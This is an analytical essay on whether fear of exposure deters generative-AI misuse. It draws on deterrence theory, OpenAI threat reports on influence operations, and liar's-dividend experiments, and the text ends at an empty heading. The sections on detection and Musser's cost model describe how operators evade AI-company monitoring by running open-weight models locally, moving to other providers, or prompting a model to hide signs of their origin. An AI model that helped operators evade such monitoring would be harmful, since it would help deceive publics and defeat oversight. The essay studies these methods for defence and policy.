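# Reputational Cost as a Brake on AI Misuse, and the Actors It Does Not Restrain

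## How fear of exposure is supposed to restrain AI misuse

Reputational cost is what an actor loses because others think worse of it. The prospect of that loss gives people one reason not to use generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) to deceive or harm others. It restrains only actors who have something to lose and expect others to find out, and actors differ widely in both respects.

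In October 2026 the campaign of Daniel Wong, a Texas Republican running for county judge, posted an AI-made video of Black supporters thanking Wong for jobs and food, then took it down "when all the controversy erupted" (Pedler, 2026, *Texas Republican judge faces backlash over AI endorsement video*). The Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that makes propaganda for the Kremlin, carried on after the EU sanctioned it in 2023. Leaked files tie it to a fake news video of June 2025 about Ukraine's president (RFE/RL, 2026, *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*). On 16 November 2026 the EU sanctioned it again, along with 24 of its staff (Martin, 2026, *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor*).

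An actor's home audience is the people whose approval, money or votes it depends on. The term excludes the people the actor harms. Wong needed the votes of Fort Bend County, where early voting had begun. The Social Design Agency needs the goodwill of officials in Moscow, so Ukrainians can despise it without it losing contracts.

### What counts as misuse, and who commits it

Misuse here covers four activities. The first is the influence operation, an organised effort to sway a public while hiding who is behind it. Generative AI can supply articles, comments and invented journalists for these operations. The second is campaign material that misleads voters about what a candidate or supporter said or did. The third is sexual deepfakes, which put a real person into sexual imagery without consent. A deepfake is AI-made video, audio or imagery that shows a real person doing or saying something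 they did not. The fourth is fraud, such as using a cloned voice to ask a relative for money.

The line between use and misuse is most disputed in campaign material. In October 2025 the campaign arm of the Senate Republicans, the NRSC, published an AI video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer with a small disclosure in one corner. Reporters from right-leaning publications criticised it anyway, and an NRSC official answered on X that opponents could "Adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose", the radio station WYSO (2025) reported. A label reduces deception only for viewers who notice it, so it seems reasonable to count such videos as misuse wherever an ordinary viewer could mistake the fake for a recording. Plenty of AI-made advertising deceives nobody and is not misuse.

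States, campaigns, firms and individuals each have a different home audience. Governments answer to their own elites and public, and to some extent to allies. Campaigns need voters and donors. Firms depend on customers, investors and staff, and individuals depend on family, friends and employers. Contractors are harder to place. These are private companies or people paid by a client, often a state, to run influence operations. The Social Design Agency is formally a company, but the audience that matters to it is its client. According to Martin, the EU alleges that the agency's major interference operations need approval from Sergey Kiriyenko, first deputy chief of staff in Russia's presidential administration.

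### Reputation, law and disruption

Exposure means making a misuse public, whether or not anyone names a culprit. Attribution means naming who is responsible, with a stated degree of confidence. Several unpleasant things can follow, and they are easy to lump together because they tend to arrive at once. The Social Design Agency has met nearly all of them: journalists published leaks from inside it, US prosecutors seized web domains that they linked to it, and governments imposed sanctions. The Council of the EU's *Russia’s FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026) justified the November listings by the threat to democracy, stability and security in the EU and elsewhere. (FIMI is the EU's abbreviation for foreign information manipulation and interference.)

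Reputational cost is separate from legal punishment, which includes sanctions, fines and prison. It is also separate from disruption, which stops an operation by technical or legal means, such as seizing a domain or banning an account. Disruption needs little more than detection, because a platform can ban an account without knowing who runs it. Legal punishment needs a named person or organisation, evidence of a certain standard, and an authority with the reach to act. Reputational cost does not need a court, but it does need a named person or organisation and a home audience that believes the accusation and objects to the conduct.

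Two campaigns removed AI-generated advertisements in October 2026, and their cases show why reputational pressure should be distinguished from legal pressure. Wong's campaign met public criticism, and its opponent, Dexter McCoy, called the video racist. In Mississippi, Scott Colom's Senate campaign removed its advertisements after Attorney General Lynn Fitch warned that they might violate state election law, as Ducre (2026) reported in *Scott Colom's campaign pulls ads after warning from Attorney General*. Colom's campaign may also have feared voters, but the warning alone is enough to explain the removal, so the case is not clear evidence that shame works.

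The same care applies when an operation survives. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) combined screenshots from a leak with earlier detection of more than 8,000 advertisements. It estimated that the Social Design Agency's propaganda on Meta's platforms drew over 123,000 clicks in the EU after the sanctions of July 2023, and earned Meta at least $338,000. The sanctions were a legal penalty that the advertising system failed to apply, so the agency's persistence partly reflects weak enforcement and cannot be attributed entirely to indifference to reputation.

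### The steps and the arithmetic

For fear of exposure to restrain anyone, a sequence of events has to be likely enough, and painful enough at the end, to outweigh what the misuse would bring. Someone detects the misuse. Someone names the actor. The home audience believes it, disapproves, and takes away something that is hard to replace. In symbols:

**Expected reputational cost = d × a × b × L**

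- *d* is the chance that someone detects the misuse.
- *a* is the chance that someone names the actor, if the misuse comes to light.
- *b* is the chance that the home audience believes the accusation, if someone makes it.
- *L* is the loss that the home audience then imposes.

Fear of exposure deters the misuse when this product, the expected loss, exceeds the gain. Because each probability is conditional on the step before it, multiplying them gives the chance that the whole sequence happens, even if the steps are not independent. If three steps each succeed half the time, the loss occurs in one case out of eight. A single step with a probability near zero can make the expected loss too small to deter misuse, even when the loss itself would be large.

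In Wong's case, the early steps went quickly. Viewers noticed visual distortions and voices that sounded alike, and nobody had to trace the publisher because the video was on the campaign's own Facebook page. The campaign then disputed attribution by insisting that a supporter who was a Black Democrat had made the video and that its staff had only posted it. A denial like this lowers *a* after the event. An actor can also try to lower *b* by calling a true report fake, and the gain from doing so is known as the liar's dividend. Open-weight models lower *d*, at the start of the sequence, because anyone can download them and run them privately, where the developer can't notice misuse.

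*L* combines disapproval and withdrawal into one number, but disapproval can occur without withdrawal. In October 2025 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that two MPs of the far-right PVV secretly managed a Facebook page full of AI-generated anti-immigrant material. One image, which showed the opposition leader Frans Timmermans in handcuffs, drew death threats in the comments. The page came down shortly after the newspaper approached the MPs. Their party leader, Geert Wilders, apologised to Timmermans and called the conduct scandalous, but announced no measures against either of them, according to DutchNews' *GroenLinks-PvdA reports PVV MPs over Timmermans AI threats* (2025). The MPs had been detected, named and condemned, but the party, which controls their places on its electoral list, had not penalised them.

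*L* should also count only the extra loss that the misuse causes. A politician whose opponents will allege trickery regardless has less to lose by cheating, because he or she would suffer some of the damage anyway.

### Where the formula comes from

The argument has the same form as Gary Becker's 1968 economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that essay, Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. On this account, people become criminals because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, so no special theory of criminal character is needed. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and other white-collar offences as well as burglary and assault.

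Let *Y* be the offender's income if the offence goes unpunished, *f* the punishment in money terms, *p* its probability, and *Y₀* the income from the best honest alternative. The person offends when

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y) > U(Y₀)

where *U* converts money into satisfaction. For someone indifferent to risk, *U* is a straight line, and the condition reduces to Y − Y₀ > p × f. The left side is the gain from offending and the right side is the expected punishment. Put d × a × b in place of *p* and *L* in place of *f*, and the result is the condition for exposure.

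The substitution changes who punishes. In Becker's model, the state chooses how much to spend on police and how heavy a sentence to impose. Nobody sets *L*, which depends on the attitudes of a home audience that may be indifferent or even approve.

### Three cases with invented numbers

Every number in the table is an invention that serves only to show how the product behaves.

| Actor | d | a | b | L | Expected cost | Gain from misuse |
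|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | $50m | $10.8m | $2m |
| Anonymous individual | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.9 | $100,000 | $540 | $5,000 |
| Contractor whose client likes publicity | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −$200,000 | −$75,600 | any |

Fear of exposure should deter the company, since its chance of detection would have to fall from 30% to under 6% before the misuse became worthwhile. The margin is wide because a company that misbehaves is fairly easy to identify and has a lot to lose if customers and investors leave.

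The individual faces the same chance of detection and a loss that would be ruinous on an ordinary income, but anonymity removes almost all of the expected loss. With a 2% chance of being named (*a* = 0.02), the loss would have to reach about $926,000 to outweigh a gain of $5,000, and few people have that much. If the chance of being named rose to roughly 19%, the original loss would be enough. More public outrage at sexual deepfakes or voice fraud would therefore do little to restrain people who expect to stay anonymous.

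*L* becomes negative for the contractor if the client reads press coverage as proof that the operation reached people, because exposure then helps to win the next contract. Better detection then makes matters worse, since raising *d* from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the expected bonus from $75,600 to $113,400. A possible example is the Social Design Agency's internal report on the June 2025 video, which falsely claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought a Dubai apartment for his mother. RFE/RL found that the report estimated a potential reach of 86 million views and also mentioned that a Ukrainian government centre had debunked the story. This fits a firm that treats attention as a result worth recording, though it does not establish that the client paid more because of it. RFE/RL does not report whether generative AI made the video, but the case is still relevant to how contractors respond to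 exposure. *L* also excludes sanctions and seized domains, which can hurt even a contractor that benefits from press coverage.

### Certainty counts for more than severity

In the risk-neutral formula, tripling the chance of detection raises the expected cost as much as tripling the loss. A company with *d* at 0.1 and a possible loss of $150m has the same expected cost, $10.8m, as the one in the table. Criminologists have good evidence that people respond to the two changes differently.

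Becker noted a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the probability of punishment affects offending more than changing its severity. Later research largely supports them. Drawing on the criminologist Daniel Nagin, the US National Institute of Justice (NIJ) ranked the certainty of being caught as a far stronger deterrent than even draconian punishment in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), partly because criminals know little about the sanctions for particular crimes. Nagin's review of work since the 1960s called the evidence for certainty "far more convincing and consistent" than that for severity, as quoted by the Death Penalty Information Center in *Deterrence is based on certainty of apprehension not severity of punishment*.

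NIJ found that the prospect of being caught deters crime, but found no evidence that deterrence grows as conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely. The nearest equivalent to capture in the exposure sequence is being detected and named, so *d* and *a* probably deserve more weight than simple multiplication gives them. The analogy is loose, since most of this evidence concerns ordinary crime and policing, and a company's board may weigh a large, unlikely loss more calmly than a burglar does. The effect seems likely to run in the same direction for AI misuse, but its size may well differ.

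The actor's beliefs also matter. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, the social psychologist Tyler (2025) described rule-breaking as a response to the perceived likelihood of capture and punishment, with perceived certainty the most important factor. The *d*, *a* and *b* in the formula are therefore the actor's own estimates, which may be wrong. Someone who overestimates detection software may hold back needlessly, while someone who has got away with a dozen fakes will lower their estimate of the risk. Tyler also cautions that deterrence works but is a costly way to obtain small gains in compliance, and that other methods can match or beat it at lower cost.

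### Restraint leaves no record

These claims are harder to test because restraint isn't visible. The public record contains only misuses that were discovered, so it leaves out those that fear prevented and those that nobody detected.

If *N* actors are tempted to misuse AI, a share *r* of them holds back, and observers detect a share *d* of the misuses that go ahead, then observers see N × (1 − r) × d cases. With invented numbers again, 1,000 tempted actors produce 200 visible cases if 60% hold back and half of the misuses come to light. At the same detection rate, 400 tempted actors who all go ahead also produce 200 visible cases, although fear of exposure restrained 600 actors in the first example and none in the second.

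Counts of political ads don't show how many deceptive ones the fear of exposure prevented. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated political ads with $137 million behind them in the US midterm campaign through 11 October 2026, according to Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026). That number includes honest ads and leaves out scripts that campaigns abandoned. Even a complete list of abandoned scripts would not isolate the effect of that fear, because people also drop deceptive ads out of scruple, for fear of the law, or because they doubt the ads would work.

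Retreats after exposure are weaker evidence than they look that fear of exposure restrains misuse. Wong's campaign had already gone ahead, so fear had not stopped it. Once the public knows, detection and naming are no longer risks, and the campaign only has to decide whether keeping the material up does it more harm than good. Deleting a post takes little effort, and a campaign can delete one while keeping others. Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York withdrew a fabricated ad about Zohran Mamdani, which a spokesperson said it had posted in error, but other AI-generated ads remained a regular part of the campaign, including a labelled Halloween video of a fake Mamdani released days before the vote, according to OPB's *NYC mayoral candidates make final push ahead of Election Day* (2025).

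Campaign operatives warned in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) that misleading AI ads risk a backlash and could make voters think the people behind them are dishonest. Their testimony is useful because it describes how they expect voters to react before any misuse takes place, but operatives have reason to sound scrupulous to a reporter, and none had to produce an ad they had shelved. Mike Collins, a Republican Senate candidate in Georgia, showed the opposite attitude in the same article. He had released a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff, whose campaign said that Georgians do not take well to liars. Collins defended the ad by saying that the team was "doing it just like the White House".

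## Detecting AI misuse and naming who did it

Covert operators try to hide who they are, unlike Daniel Wong's campaign, which posted its AI video under its own name. The chance that a covert operation is detected (*d*) and the chance that someone names the actor behind it (*a*) depend on what evidence investigators can see and how far they can trace it. AI companies now investigate alongside social media platforms, research firms and governments, and each holds a different part of the evidence.

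### What an AI company sees

A social media platform receives the finished post, while the company that runs a chatbot also has the request that produced it and sometimes a manager's comments on the draft. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user who was writing English-language articles about African politics and pasted in instructions in Russian from someone the user called a manager.

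Operators often write prompts in their own language and ask for output in another. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, so operators there connect through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Neither clue proves much alone, since plenty of ordinary people use VPNs and write in Russian. The instructions in a prompt can be stronger evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how operators promoting an invented research institute told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian. This removed the signs from the published posts, but the instruction stayed in OpenAI's records as a plain statement of intent.

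Investigators also look for accounts that work on the same material. In the research institute case, one user wrote posts for a German-language Telegram channel, and another made logos for a dozen channels, including that one.

The most revealing evidence is often routine paperwork, such as reports to superiors. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned the Russian accounts behind an operation in Latin America that it named Dark Clark. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them make campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, said in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that this shortcut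 "helped get them caught". Such reports need careful reading because the people writing them want to impress a boss, and some of the Russians took credit for events they had not caused.

Much suspicious activity looks ordinary, because a propagandist and a small business could both need to translate a text, fix code or build a website. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in this grey zone and explains that the company judges patterns of behaviour rather than single exchanges. This protects innocent users but also makes careful operators harder to detect, so *d* stays below one even on a closely monitored service.

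### Matching prompts to public posts

A prompt shows only what someone wanted to do, so investigators search for the output in public to show that it happened. OpenAI did this with accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X. One user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. None of those accounts declared a connection to Rybar, but the matching text linked them to the operation.

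Light editing does not always defeat this method. An article on a Ghanaian news site was missing the long dashes from the ChatGPT original. This garbled one sentence, but enough of the text still matched to identify it.

Matching is harder when the operator makes the public material elsewhere. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. Later that month the same user asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

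The status report mentioned a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". Investigators searched for the hashtag and found it on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv from late October, alongside memes on topics listed in the report. The campaign reached very few people, and its most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views.

The user called this kind of work "cyber special operations". Other prompts described a website called "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published dissidents' personal details. The name matched the logo of a site that OpenAI had tied in 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence network. In 2023, Meta had attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

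Outsiders can check hashtags and logos, but they have to take OpenAI's word for the prompts. This is a weakness of threat reports, because the company making the accusation also holds the only copy of its best evidence.

### What platforms and researchers add

Platforms can see when an account was created, who administers it and what it used to be called. Facebook's public page details listed administrators in Russia and Ukraine for some pages that posed as African news outlets. One of them, Kenya Watchtower, was originally called "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operators bought an old page and renamed it. OpenAI began investigating that operation after a lead from Meta.

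AI companies also pass information to platforms, as happened with the International Burke Institute. This research institute presented itself as an Israel-based community of experts, with a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI reviewed 36 articles on the institute's site and found that 34 came from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. An article on Germany referred to "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, the coalition's usual nickname, so a machine had probably translated the article from a Slavic original.

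Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations, former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, found that the institute listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. Brandt writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing OpenAI's information, and that Meta reported attempts to plant fabricated papers on genuine academic platforms. The institute rejected press coverage of the findings.

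Google's threat analysts and research firms such as Graphika follow the same networks for years. They track web domains, images and slogans, so a reused cartoon can connect a new operation to an old one. Google is unusually well placed to make these connections because it runs both a chatbot and YouTube. Reused content is weaker evidence than a shared administrator or server, though, because anyone can copy it.

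### What takes a government or a leak

An AI company can learn from a user's prompts that the user works for a police bureau. It usually cannot establish who paid the user or gave the orders, because that evidence is in bank records, personnel files and private messages. Governments can compel disclosure of such evidence or intercept it, and leaks sometimes expose it, as they did with the Social Design Agency. In 2023 the US Justice Department charged 34 Chinese police officers over a campaign to harass dissidents abroad. Some of the tactics in that case closely resemble those the ChatGPT user described more than two years later, but the user's prompts did not give OpenAI a list of officers.

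OpenAI also did not attribute the Dark Clark campaign to a specific actor, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, although it found signs of a connection to a Russian organisation known as Politology or La Compania. That organisation is a reported successor to the influence operations of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin.

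### What "likely" means

Claims in threat reports are graded with words borrowed from intelligence analysis. The US intelligence community's standard defines "likely" as a 55% to 80% probability and "very likely" as 80% to 95%. OpenAI attaches no percentages, so these ranges are only a guide to its usage. If it uses "likely" in the same way, 20% to 45% of the claims it labels "likely" would be wrong.

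OpenAI judged that the Burke Institute accounts "very likely" originated in Russia. Its *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) uses more cautious wording, describing a set of accounts as "potentially affiliated" with a covert operation from China. "Consistent with" is a weaker claim than it sounds, since the same evidence can fit several explanations.

Whom a report identifies matters as much as the level of confidence it states. A report can identify the country with high confidence without identifying the employer. A home audience can only punish a person or organisation it can identify, so for reputational purposes *a* may be close to zero even when the country is almost certain.

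### Two clusters from China

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China.) OpenAI used much the same methods on both clusters but got further with one than the other.

OpenAI named one cluster Data Center Bandwagon. Its users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and connected through VPNs, so OpenAI judged that they were likely in China. They asked for short comments in the voices of Americans who blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. They also asked for comic strips, based on a regional newspaper's reporting, about a power grid operator's capacity auction, in which generators bid to guarantee future supply. OpenAI found the comments and images on X, where likely inauthentic accounts had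 posted them beside links to genuine news stories.

The users asked ChatGPT to edit work reports on how to build believable personas, keep backup accounts and separate their activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. From this and similar material, OpenAI concluded that the users were likely part of a social media team at a private Chinese technology company, working for provincial-level government clients.

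OpenAI started from the same clues with the other cluster, Tech and Tariffs. Its users asked for comments and cartoons attacking US trade policy, and specified that the cartoons show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. Their vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system. They requested risk assessments of protests, petitioners and crowd movements in Shanghai, and one user called the accounts they ran a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters. OpenAI concluded that the work likely served the interests of the Chinese Communist Party, but could not establish which institution employed the users.

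OpenAI also connected this cluster to a network on X that falsely claimed hackers had compromised ChatGPT users' data. None of the network's accounts appeared to have posted text from ChatGPT, so the connection is based on their behaviour. They repeatedly amplified Tech and Tariffs accounts, and accounts from both groups once quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. The quoting accounts dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers. X appears to have suspended them all independently.

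An account that posted the Trump cartoon had also shared images of the Philippine president that had appeared earlier in the Nine-emdash Line operation. OpenAI said this was not enough to link the two conclusively.

OpenAI did not publish the name of the technology company in the Data Center Bandwagon case. The company's provincial clients presumably knew whom they had hired, but potential customers who might object to such work had no name to look for. The bans disrupted both operations, but a home audience could not learn whom to punish from either report of where the operations came from.

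### The Breakout Scale

Many investigators use the Breakout Scale to compare how far operations spread. Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, published it through the Brookings Institution in 2020. Its six categories rank operations by the kind of audience they reached.

| Category | What it takes | An operation OpenAI rated there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no spread beyond the operation's own accounts | Tech and Tariffs (June 2026) |
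| 2 | Several platforms, but little sign that real people passed it on | Vague Focus, a covert operation with a fake news account |
| 3 | Several platforms and some real communities | Burke Institute (low end), Rybar-linked accounts (top end) |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry it | The African articles (low end) |
| 5 | A celebrity or public figure amplifies it | Dark Clark |
| 6 | It prompts a policy response or a call to violence | None |

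OpenAI rated Tech and Tariffs Category 1 because the activity stayed on one platform and most posts drew little or no engagement. It found no meaningful breakout for Data Center Bandwagon either.

Dark Clark was the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI disrupted. Its Russian operators claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

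An operation's category does not measure its audience size or persuasiveness. Rybar's main Russian-language Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, but its operation stayed in Category 3 because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet amplify it. An operation defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina, reached the low end of Category 4 by placing articles on regional news sites, although its Facebook posts typically drew single-digit engagement.

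The ratings have risen since May 2024, when none of the five operations OpenAI had disrupted scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Part of the rise may come from investigators finding better-hidden operations. It also reflects operators placing stories in established outlets, which appeared to reach more people than running fake accounts, according to OpenAI findings reported by NPR.

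### Where detection breaks

An operator who runs an open-weight model locally leaves no prompts for an AI company to see. The "cyber special operations" reports described such use, and one monthly report claimed that teams in a single province had experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm the claim. Platforms can still catch the resulting posts, and according to the user, they took down almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi accounts within days. But they don't have the evidence about planning and employers that prompts can provide.

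An operator can also move to another hosted service. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an operation it called A2Z. Anthropic later exposed an operation on its own service, and OpenAI recognised the same actor behind both, crediting Anthropic's detailed public reporting for the connection. A ban at one company therefore does little to warn another unless they share information.

Some operators return to the company that banned them. OpenAI (2025) described renewed activity by Stop News, a Russian operation that criticised France and the US in Africa. Its users had ChatGPT write video prompts that appeared to be for other companies' models.

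Outsourcing makes it harder to trace AI misuse to the client behind it. The Argentine campaign involved a for-hire actor in Pakistan and other users in several countries who mainly wrote in Russian. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers both Dark Clark and an Iranian operation that invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles. OpenAI thought the Iranian operation looked like a commercial influence campaign but could not identify the people or organisations behind it. Finding a contractor may be enough to ban its accounts, but a state client can still deny any connection.

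AI has also made operators harder to tell apart. Clumsy English used to expose foreign propagandists, and Linvill doubted that a few years ago an Iranian operation could have written convincingly enough for legitimate outlets. Investigators often inferred a state's involvement in a hack from the skill of the attack. Anthropic (2026) reported that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is responsible, because AI has improved every layer of offensive operations.

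### What a 2023 cost model predicted

Before the first threat reports appeared, Musser (2023) asked in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* when a propagandist would choose a monitored model over one that nobody can monitor.

Musser used reporting on Russian propaganda jobs to estimate that workers earn $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and write 5 to 25 posts an hour. At the midpoints, a human-written post costs about 36 cents. A worker who only checks machine drafts might go six times as fast, so each draft would cost about 7 cents, including a cent to run the model. If three-quarters of the drafts are usable, each usable post costs about 9 cents.

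Monitoring adds the nuisance of a ban, after which someone has to spend between half an hour and two hours getting back in. The monitored model stays cheaper as long as

**k × F < r × (m/o − 1)**

Here *k* is the chance that a draft leads to a ban, *F* is the cost of starting again, and *r* is the cost of producing and checking a draft. *m* and *o* are the shares of usable drafts from the monitored and open models.

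If the open model yields 90% as many usable drafts, the right side comes to about 0.8 cents, and *F* at the midpoints is $6.84. The propagandist should therefore switch to the open model once the company catches more than about one draft in 870. Musser's simulation, which drew from the full ranges, put the threshold nearer one in 500. Better monitoring beyond that point adds no cost, because the propagandist has already switched. Over a campaign of ten million posts, Musser found that monitoring would cost this propagandist less than $250,000. Without an open model, and with three-quarters of drafts usable, monitoring would have to catch about 4% of drafts to push the propagandist back to writing by hand.

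*F* includes only lost working time. If each ban also cost the operator a hypothetical $1,000 in reputation, the switching point would fall to about one draft in 128,000. An operator who cares only about cost would then move to a private model and keep producing propaganda.

Operators have followed the prediction only in part. The Chinese police teams apparently did adopt local models. Yet the users behind both June 2026 clusters chose ChatGPT to attack American technology even though Chinese models were available, and OpenAI could not determine why. Musser had noted that propagandists may settle for whatever is easiest to start using. Also, if the monitored model is equally capable and monitoring catches one draft in a thousand, Musser's figures imply that spending $600 to adapt an open model pays off only beyond roughly 130,000 drafts.

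The model also estimates the cost of short social media posts, but some operators no longer use chatbots mainly to write them. Dark Clark's staff mostly wanted help with their reports, so the saving per post hardly mattered to them. The main drawback of using a monitored service was the evidence they left on it.

### Who exposes foreign operations now

The US government has closed or cut back most of the bodies that used to expose foreign influence. The State Department's Global Engagement Center shut in December 2024 after Congress let its authority lapse, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor office in April 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. That month the cybersecurity agency CISA put on leave staff who worked on election disinformation. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard,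 announced plans to fold the core functions of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, Brandt's former office, into other parts of the organisation.

The Justice Department can still prosecute, though Bondi told prosecutors to reserve criminal charges under foreign-agent laws for conduct resembling traditional espionage. The Treasury can still impose sanctions, and intelligence agencies can still collect evidence. The cuts mainly removed the staff who connected that evidence and warned the public or the platforms. Some allies still do this work openly. France's Viginum, a state agency that tracks foreign digital interference, published a detailed study of the Russian operation Storm-1516 in May 2025.

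More of the work of detecting and naming misuse now falls on companies. Brandt argued that AI labs should publish threat reports as routinely as social media companies have, because the labs see activity that platforms and governments may miss. OpenAI says it shared its October 2026 findings with the relevant authorities, but it cannot subpoena a bank or charge a suspect. It also has a stake in some of its findings, since both June 2026 clusters promoted messages hostile to the American AI industry, and one was linked to attacks on OpenAI.

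### What the counts leave out

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing reports, and October 2025. These included scams and hacking as well as influence operations. Its reports of February, June, August and October 2026 describe another twelve cases, which would bring the total to more than 50. Anthropic's September 2026 report covered eight months of disruptions, including a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign, according to Reuters.

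These are the cases in which concealment failed and a company chose to publish. They overrepresent people who used a monitored service and wrote candidly about their work on it, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of operations investigators catch. The Chinese police teams appear in these cases because one user polished status reports with ChatGPT. If that person had used a local copy of DeepSeek or Qwen instead, OpenAI would have had no prompts to investigate.

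## Whether an exposure is believed and undoes the harm

After investigators detect a misuse and name the right person, the home audience still has to believe them. The chance that it does is *b* in the formula for expected reputational cost. Belief can also come too late to undo the harm. If a campaign uses a fake to turn voters against an opponent, it keeps that advantage unless the exposure wins those voters back, so it may accept some disgrace in exchange for a lasting gain.

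### Calling a true report fake

In 2019 the American legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. They worried that public awareness of deepfakes would make false denials more plausible. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the idea in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022.

Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others read an invented statement that dismissed the story as false. One version stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. The measure of support combined participants' answers on whether they would support, defend, vote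 for and donate to the politician. Changes in support are given in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely answers vary. Political psychologists usually treat 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

Among participants who read about the scandal as text, the statement about uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and the statement blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false denial. Blaming opponents raised support most among members of the politician's own party (0.28), but also raised it among members of the other party (0.17).

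It is less clear that the denials changed what people believed. Three experiments found no significant effect on belief in the scandal. In the last one, the researchers asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words, and the share who thought so fell from 44% to about 36%. A denial may therefore also work by giving people a reason to stand by a politician they still suspect. In the formula, that would reduce the loss *L* without changing *b*.

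In the remaining experiment, false claims of misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology did. A plain denial that did not mention misinformation fell between the two, and its difference from the claim of misinformation was too small to separate from chance. These results therefore do not establish that calling a true story misinformation works better than simply denying it, as politicians did long before deepfakes existed.

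Participants also saw the scandal and the denial almost together, which probably makes the denial look more effective than it would be otherwise. When the researchers followed a false denial with a fact-check rejecting it, the politician's gain in support disappeared.

### Denials against video

Video was harder to deny. Schiff and colleagues showed some participants the original clips, and the statement about uncertainty did not raise support in either experiment that used them. Blaming opponents did not raise support among people who saw video in February 2021, but it raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. Over that period, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. Greater familiarity with deepfakes may explain the change, but the second experiment also took place just after the midterm elections and recruited people through a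 different survey platform.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a much larger dividend for video. Early in 2024, they showed 182 German-speaking participants genuine footage of one of two US state legislators slurring their words in a speech. Participants imagined seeing the clip on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk, then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the first legislator scored 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology. The second scored 4.07 and 3.01, respectively.

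The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Grohmann and colleagues compared the lie only with an apology, which meant admitting to the conduct, while Schiff and colleagues compared it with silence. Part of the gap in the German study may therefore reflect the harm done by confessing. Participants' suspicion that the footage was manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the lie's advantage. The German participants were also mostly students and knew little about the politicians beforehand, whereas the American participants found half of the clips somewhat familiar.

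The difference between text and video matters for AI misuse because much of the evidence against covert operators is text, such as prompts and status reports, and a person named in a threat report can claim it was made up.

### Two denials and an ambiguous case

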